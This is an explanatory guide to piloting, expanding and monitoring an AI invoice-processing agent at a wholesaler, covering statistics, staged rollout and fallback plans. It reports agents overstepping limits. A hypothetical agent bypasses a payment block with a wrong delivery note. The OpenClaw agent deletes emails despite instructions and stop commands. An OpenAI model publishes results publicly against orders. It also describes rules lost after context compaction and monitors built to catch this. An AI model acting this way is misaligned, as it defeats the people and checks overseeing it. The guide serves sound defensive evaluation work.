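The wholesaler needs a comparison group of invoices that clerks process by hand over the same period. Comparing this month with last month would confuse the agent's effect with that of a new supplier, a holiday or a change in staff. Using volunteers would also distort the comparison, because they differ from their colleagues. At the software company, people who took up AI early were far more productive even before they used it.

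Software can randomly assign each invoice to the agent or a clerk as it arrives. This prevents anyone from steering difficult invoices towards or away from the agent. Each invoice should count in the group it was assigned to, even if the agent can't finish it and a clerk has to. Otherwise, the agent's results would leave out these failures.

Assigning invoices to groups individually can cause problems when the invoices affect one another. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice, one copy might go to each group, and neither group would see a duplicate. The wholesaler can avoid this by assigning whole suppliers, but then one large supplier that often raises disputes can sway the result, and the pilot needs more invoices to be equally precise. METR describes a similar trade-off in assigning each developer to work either with or without AI. This would stop developers holding back particular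 tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

**Staggered assignment.** If the wholesaler can't run both methods side by side in one office, its branches can start using the agent in different months, in an order drawn by lot. The estimate is then

effect = change where the agent started − change where it hadn't yet started

If disputes rise from 1.0% to 2.0% in the branch that starts using the tool and from 1.0% to 1.2% in the others, the estimated effect is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 percentage points. This assumes that disputes would otherwise have changed equally in all the branches. He et al. rely on a similar assumption. They found that output was flat before developers started using AI, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

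Before the pilot starts, the plan should state the measures, how to calculate them, the limits on harm and the end date. If the wholesaler instead looks through 20 unrelated measures afterwards, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level, even if the agent affects none of them. A manager who likes the agent could then report that one. The plan should also say what would stop the pilot early, such as a payment to a fraudster, and what happens if the supplier updates the model halfway through.

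The pilot needs enough time for disputes to arrive, because many suppliers notice a wrong payment only when they next check their accounts. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 invoices processed by hand eventually lead to disputes, compared with 90 of the 5,000 handled by the agent, but only a third of the disputes arrive in the first month. The wholesaler would see about 17 and 30 disputes in that month, a difference that could still be due to chance. It can stop assigning invoices after a month but should keep counting disputes about them for several more months.

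Benefits can also take time to appear. At the software company, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and doubled after around nine months. A short pilot can therefore underestimate both the gains and the harm, and clerks need some practice with the agent before the wholesaler starts measuring.

### A result that points both ways

In the wholesaler's pilot, software randomly assigns 5,000 invoices to each group. The clerks check every proposal and correct the wrong ones. These figures are also assumptions.

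| | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk time per invoice | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Invoices per clerk per hour | 15 | 24 |
| Supplier disputes | 50 (1.0%) | 90 (1.8%) |

Output per clerk has risen by 60%, and the dispute rate has risen by 0.8 percentage points. The 95% interval for that difference is

0.018 − 0.010 ± 1.96 × √(0.018 × 0.982 ÷ 5,000 + 0.010 × 0.990 ÷ 5,000)

or about 0.3 to 1.3 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the increase, though its size is uncertain. The true interval is wider if a few suppliers account for most of the disputes.

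The 60% matters to the goal only because it lowers the cost. At 10,000 invoices a month, the agent saves 250 hours of clerks' time, worth £7,500, or £3,500 after the £4,000 licence. The wholesaler saves this money only if it can use those hours, for instance by cutting overtime.

The agent would also cause about 80 extra disputes a month, so the £3,500 monthly saving disappears if each costs more than about £44. That break-even cost is £117 at the low end of the interval (30 extra disputes) and £27 at the high end (130). If the only cost of a typical dispute is £15 for half an hour of a clerk's time, the wholesaler still saves £2,300 a month. If each dispute means a £300 loss, the extra disputes cost £24,000 a month and the agent leaves the wholesaler £20,500 a month worse off.

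The wholesaler therefore needs more than these two percentages to judge the pilot. It has to find out what the disputes were about and what they cost, and check its random sample for wrong payments that no supplier disputed. A saving wouldn't be enough to make the pilot a success if the extra disputes exceeded the limit the wholesaler had set beforehand, because it chose that limit to protect its relations with suppliers as well as its money.

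A pilot of this size can miss smaller harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in disputes from 1.0% to 1.3%, the wholesaler would need about 20,000 invoices in each group, or four months of all its invoices. If it finds no significant difference with 5,000, it should report the confidence interval rather than conclude that the agent is harmless.

### Finding the cause of a bad result

A bad result can mean that the wholesaler specified the wrong goal, that the agent pursued the right goal badly, or that it broke a rule. To tell these apart, someone has to compare the disputed payments with the agent's instructions and the audit record.

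| Reason for the dispute | By hand | With the agent | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 15 | 35 | The agent followed an instruction to process as many invoices a day as possible, so it left the long ones until last |
| Wrong amount | 30 | 44 | The agent misread credit notes, which reduce what the wholesaler owes |
| Payment refused because another invoice had used the delivery note | 0 | 6 | The agent had attached the wrong delivery note to get an earlier payment past a block |
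| Other | 5 | 5 | No pattern |

The late payments come from a wrongly specified goal. The agent followed its instructions, so a more capable model might pay the long invoices even later. The wholesaler has to instruct the agent to pay each invoice correctly by its due date, and stop judging it by its daily count.

The agent had the right instructions for the credit notes but carried them out badly, so rewriting the goal would achieve little. The supplier may be able to improve how the agent reads credit notes, or the wholesaler can have clerks process those invoices by hand. The difference between 30 and 44 could be due to chance, so the wholesaler should test the agent on more credit notes before paying for a fix.

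The delivery notes are a more serious problem, even though they led to only six disputes. The agent broke a rule to pay on time, and the suppliers whose invoices it paid that way had no reason to complain. A firmer instruction would not be enough. The wholesaler should take away the agent's permission to attach delivery notes, have the payment system check each note against its order, and search all 5,000 payments for other cases.

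The instruction to process as many invoices as possible may also have made the agent more likely to get around the block, so the wholesaler should correct the instruction as well as the permission. It then has to test the changed agent on new invoices, because the old results are from before the changes.

Rule checks have to cover successful payments too. An agent might split a £14,000 invoice into two payments of £7,000 to avoid the manager approval required above £10,000. The supplier gets the right amount on time, and the payment counts as a success on every other measure. Even if the wholesaler finds no rule breaches in 5,000 payments, the true breach rate could be as high as about 0.06%, or six a month once the agent handles all 10,000 invoices.

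## Deciding whether to expand, hold or withdraw

Once the wholesaler has corrected the agent's instructions, removed its permission to attach delivery notes and tested it on new invoices, managers will probably want to use it more widely. They could also hold, keeping the present use until they have better evidence, or withdraw the agent. Good pilot results don't by themselves justify expansion, because they apply to the pilot's clerks, invoices, data, permissions and level of review, and any expansion changes at least one of these.

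### Ways of expanding

| Expansion | Example | What the pilot leaves open | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users | Five clerks approve proposals instead of two | Whether the new clerks catch as many errors | Their own catch rate, from seeded errors |
| More cases | The agent also handles invoices in euros | How often it gets unfamiliar invoices wrong | A separate error count for each new kind |
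| More data | The agent also reads contracts and old emails | Whether it still follows its rules with so much more text | Old cases run again with the new data, in long sessions |
| More permissions | The agent can correct suppliers' bank details | What damage it could do with the new permission | Tests of the limits in a test copy, and a new check of the log fields |
| Less review | Clerks approve only flagged payments | How often the agent is wrong before anyone corrects it | The error rate of its original proposals |

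Managers can misread the evidence for reducing review. If 200 of 10,000 proposed payments are wrong and clerks catch 140 of them, only 0.6% of the payments made are wrong. A manager who removes the clerks because of that figure will raise the error rate to 2%.

New permissions often also mean longer chains of actions. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who warned that an agent with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the steps fail independently, all 20 succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Newer agents may be more accurate on each step, but good results on short tasks are still not enough to show that an agent will do well on long ones.

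Ideally, the wholesaler should make one change at a time. If it adds euro invoices and drops the approval step in the same week, it won't know which change caused any rise in errors.

### Four stages

TechRadar's *From Black Box to White Box*, an opinion piece by the chief information officer of the IT company Globant, recommends "progressive exposure", widening an agent's access as it proves reliable. The article doesn't compare this with faster expansion or set thresholds for each step. The table gives assumed thresholds for the wholesaler. Here, a serious error means sending money to the wrong account or getting round a limit, not misreading an amount.

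| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to enter | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs beside staff | Software stores the agent's proposals, and clerks pay invoices as before | The tool meets the required conditions, and an outsider can reconstruct test payments | The agent changes anything in a live system (it goes out of use) |
| Proposes | A clerk approves or rejects every payment | At most 2% of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and the payment system enforces approval | A payment leaves without approval, or the clerks' catch rate falls below the minimum |
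| Acts within limits | The agent pays invoices under £500 to known accounts, up to £40,000 a day, and clerks check each one the next day | 3,000 proposals of this kind without a serious error, and a successful stop drill | One serious error |
| Acts with sampled review | Clerks approve flagged payments and check 400 of the others each month | Another 3,000 payments without a serious error, over at least three months | One serious error, 15 wrong payments in a month's sample, or a month without a sample |

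While the agent runs beside staff, the wholesaler pays for the licence and saves no time, but it learns the agent's error rate without risking money on the agent's mistakes. Software can compare each payment the agent proposes with what the clerk paid and pass the differences to someone other than the clerk. That person should also check some cases where the two agree, because the agent and the clerk may have made the same mistake.

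The first stage can't show how clerks will treat the proposals once they depend on them, or what the agent does when the payment system rejects a payment. The wholesaler learns both only in the second stage, so it shouldn't skip to the third, however good the figures are.

After a serious error, the wholesaler should move the agent back one stage if it understands the cause, and back to the first stage if it doesn't.

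### How much a clean run proves

The table asks for 3,000 cases because a shorter run leaves too much room for luck. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance that n independent invoices all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For small rates, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3. Therefore

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

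| Clean invoices | Upper bound | Serious errors a month at full volume |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 300 clean invoices, the agent could still be sending 100 payments a month to wrong accounts. At £1,500 each, that would put £150,000 a month at risk. These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts. The true error rate may be zero, but 300 clean invoices can't rule out 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula for this bound to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no complications. It works for more than about 30 cases.

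The formula assumes that the cases are independent and equally likely to go wrong, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. Invoices from one supplier usually share a layout, so the agent will tend to read them all correctly or all wrongly. If 3,000 clean invoices came from only 60 suppliers, the wholesaler has in effect tested 60 layouts, and the agent could still misread up to 3 ÷ 60 = 5% of other suppliers' layouts.

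The bound can also be low overall but high for a rare kind of invoice. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the formula applies to subgroups too. If only 150 of the 3,000 invoices involved credit notes, the bound for those invoices is 2%.

The strength of a clean result also depends on how thorough the checks were. When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how carefully the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the wholesaler's checks find only 70% of serious errors, the bound after 3,000 apparently clean invoices is 3 ÷ (0.7 × 3,000), or about 0.14%. An invoice should count as clean only after the supplier has had time to complain.

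The bound is deliberately pessimistic, so it can mislead in comparisons. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing it with ordinary estimates. For example, clerks who made 10 serious errors in 5,000 invoices have an observed rate of 0.2%. An agent that made none in 300 has a bound of 1%, but that doesn't mean its error rate is five times theirs. The wholesaler should compare the ranges for the clerks and the agent, or test the agent on more invoices.

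### Checking again and again

A manager who wants to expand may restart the count after every serious error and wait for a run of 3,000 clean invoices. An agent that makes a serious error on 1 in 1,000 invoices has a 5% chance of such a run on each attempt, and about a 40% chance of achieving it at least once in ten attempts. With enough attempts, it is almost certain to pass. The wholesaler can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and allowing a new one only after someone has found and fixed the cause of the last error.

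Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer a more exact solution in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next case will fail in a way nobody has yet seen. They focus on new kinds of failure because developers can fix known ones or plan for them. The bound holds across all checks simultaneously, so testers can check it after each case and stop as soon as it is low enough.

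An older method, the Good-Turing estimate, gives a rough figure for the same chance:

kinds of failure seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

If 5,000 invoices produced four kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimated rate of unfamiliar failures is 0.08%, or eight a month at full volume. Li and colleagues tried their method on artificial data and records of programming agents, so nobody knows how well it works for payments. But the wholesaler can use the idea without the mathematics. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, it should keep testing, even if total errors are falling.

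### Changes that restart the count

The 3,000 clean invoices are evidence about one agent under one set of conditions. The wholesaler should decide in advance which changes would make that evidence out of date.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or changed instructions | The full count of clean cases |
| New permission or software tool | The full count, and tests of the limits |
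| New kind of invoice | The count for that kind |
| Much longer sessions or more documents | Tests of whether the agent still follows its rules late in a session |
| New reviewers or a new approval window | The seeded-error test |
| New log format | The reconstruction of real payments |

At two minutes an invoice, checking 3,000 takes 100 hours and costs £3,000. The pilot suggested a saving of £3,500 a month before the cost of any extra disputes, so repeating these checks for a monthly model change could use up nearly all of it. The wholesaler could ask the supplier to keep each version available for six months. It could also run each new version on stored invoices whose correct payments it already knows, use software to compare the results, and then check a smaller number of new invoices. Stored invoices can reveal old faults that have returned, but not how the agent handles new conditions.

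### The email agent that lost its instruction

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. The agent ran on her Mac mini and took instructions from her phone. In February 2026, she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, ended with "don't action until I tell you to".

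The agent began deleting emails anyway. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capital letters, but it kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended its processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

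Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes a message in which the agent said it had binned or archived hundreds of emails, and TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt* gives a figure of more than 200. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only a reported attempt to delete emails.

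Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long session nears that limit, the agent's software replaces the older text with a summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the large inbox filled the window, and that Yue's instruction was only part of the chat.

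Her explanation is plausible but unproven. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. When she asked the agent afterwards, it replied that it remembered her instruction and had broken it. That reply contradicts her explanation, but a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

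If Yue was right, the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so her weeks of success included no sessions with it. For such sessions n was zero, and the 3/n rule gives no bound on their failure rate. She apparently hadn't tested stopping the agent from her phone either. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message, but her messages contained other words. A clerk in a hurry may not remember the exact wording either, which is a good reason to provide a stop button.

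### Why limits belong outside the prompt

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a different model. Their agent had to suggest deletions and wait for approval. Before compaction, it made no unapproved deletions in 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and the agent made unapproved deletions in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the rule. When the researchers restated the rule after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions.

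Rules specific to one company seem especially easy to lose when a model's context is compacted into a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models, which broke no rules while the full text was in view but broke them in 30% of cases after compaction. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a $100 limit on purchases, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing personal data. Two of the models were hardly affected. Chen kept the summaries very short, and longer ones led to fewer violations.

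An accounts manager might not notice such a loss from the agent's results. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long programming tasks. More frequent compaction barely changed the scores of the two models with large context windows that compacted often enough to compare. But on one set of tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and about two were missing after the tenth compaction. The agents could reread their own files to recover their progress, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The wholesaler's agent could similarly keep reading invoices correctly after losing the rule about manager approval.

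Handling the prompt better does help. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software left out of compaction. But a model can still break a rule that is in its context, as sometimes happened in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If Yue's mail account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, the worst result of losing an instruction would have been a bad suggestion. The TechRadar article on prompts makes a similar argument, though its author works for a company that sells agent platforms. The wholesaler can follow the advice without a new platform, because its payment system can already block a payment that no clerk has approved.

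The payment system can't enforce rules that need judgement, such as the one on delivery charges, so a clerk still has to apply those.

Before letting the agent act on its own, the wholesaler should run a test copy through the longest session it expects, perhaps 1,500 invoices at the end of a month. After several compactions, a tester should give the copy an invoice above the agent's payment limit. An attempt to pay counts as a failure, even if the payment system blocks it.

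### How OpenAI paused a model and brought it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew an AI system from its own staff. OpenAI had given some of them monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, but paused access after the model did things that the tests before deployment hadn't revealed. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only internally.

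It then built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run instead of one action at a time, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

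Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI made the first safeguards deliberately strict and later adjusted them to interrupt less often.

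OpenAI is describing its own decision and gives no figures for the replay, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. On the day it published the post, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A company that has made one use of AI safer still has to examine its other uses of AI.

OpenAI's sequence of steps would suit the wholesaler. After a serious error, it could withdraw the agent's permissions, find the cause, add the case to its tests, improve the monitoring and replay the old failures before restarting the agent at an earlier stage. The wholesaler can't retrain the model, so it would need the supplier for some fixes.

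A supplier could make a similar decision before releasing a model, for instance if the model went beyond its authorised scope in internal tests. A deployer therefore shouldn't build its expansion plan around an unreleased model.

### Monitoring and the authority to decide

After expansion, the wholesaler needs to notice gradual decline as well as serious errors. At an error rate of 2%, a monthly random sample of 400 payments should contain about eight wrong ones. Under the table of stages, the agent goes back to an earlier stage if the sample contains 15 or more. At a steady 2%, chance alone would cause that about once in five years. But if the true error rate doubled to 4%, the first month's sample would have only about a 63% chance of reaching 15.

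A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. With a threshold of 12 wrong payments, the wholesaler would notice a doubled rate in the first month about 87% of the time and have a false alarm in about 11% of months. It could therefore pause expansion and investigate at 12, and move the agent back at 15.

The wholesaler should also count the payments its payment system blocks. A blocked payment costs nothing, but a rise from two a month to 20 may mean that the agent has started to lose its rules. The wholesaler still has to seed errors to measure what share the clerks catch, and it should set an alarm for gaps in the log.

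TechRadar's piece on progressive exposure recommends that each agent have a designated business owner accountable for its purpose, boundaries and performance. For the wholesaler, the accounts manager could take this role and act on these figures. But a manager who has promised savings has a reason to expand too early, so a second person from outside the department should have to approve any expansion. They should write down the evidence, the new limits and the date of the next review.

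The clerk on duty should be able to move the agent back without a manager's agreement, as with the stop control, and the two managers can discuss the cause later. The managers also need a deadline for any hold, because otherwise the agent could stay in use for a year while "under review". The wholesaler should withdraw the agent if nobody can explain a serious error, if the same fault returns after a fix, or if the checks cost more than the agent saves.

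### Keeping a way back

Withdrawal is realistic only if the wholesaler can still pay its suppliers without the agent. Suppose it expands to sampled review and cuts its accounts team from five clerks to two. At four minutes an invoice, two clerks working eight hours can process 240 of the day's 500 invoices by hand, so the backlog grows by 260 a day. After ten working days, 2,600 invoices worth about £3.9 million are waiting, and a manager under that pressure may switch a faulty agent back on.

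The old process can disappear in several ways. Clerks leave, and those who stay may lose practice. The licence for the previous software expires. Nobody updates the written procedure when a supplier changes its terms. People who leave also take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which supplier always sends a corrected invoice two days later.

In an emergency, the wholesaler would need the same staff hours that the agent saves, so keeping them all in reserve would defeat the purpose of buying it. Some partial solutions are cheaper. Former accounts clerks could work in other departments and return when necessary, or an outside bookkeeping firm could agree to provide staff within a few days. The fixed-rule software from the earlier comparison could process 200 of the 500 daily invoices for £2,000 a month. The remaining 300 are awkward and take five minutes each, so two clerks could handle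 192 of them a day. The backlog would then grow by 108 a day instead of 260, giving the wholesaler more than twice as long to find help.

There is still little evidence that reviewers permanently lose their skills, but the wholesaler can test its own clerks' skills. Once a quarter, they could process a full day's invoices by hand while someone records the time and checks the payments. If the average time per invoice rises from four minutes to six, 500 invoices will take 50 hours instead of 33, and either the clerks need more regular practice or the fallback plan needs more people.

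The wholesaler should also separate expansion from steps that are hard to reverse. It can let the agent release payments in March but keep the old software and staff until the agent has been through a financial year-end, when unusual invoices arrive and auditors ask questions. The business case should include the cost of these extra months from the start.
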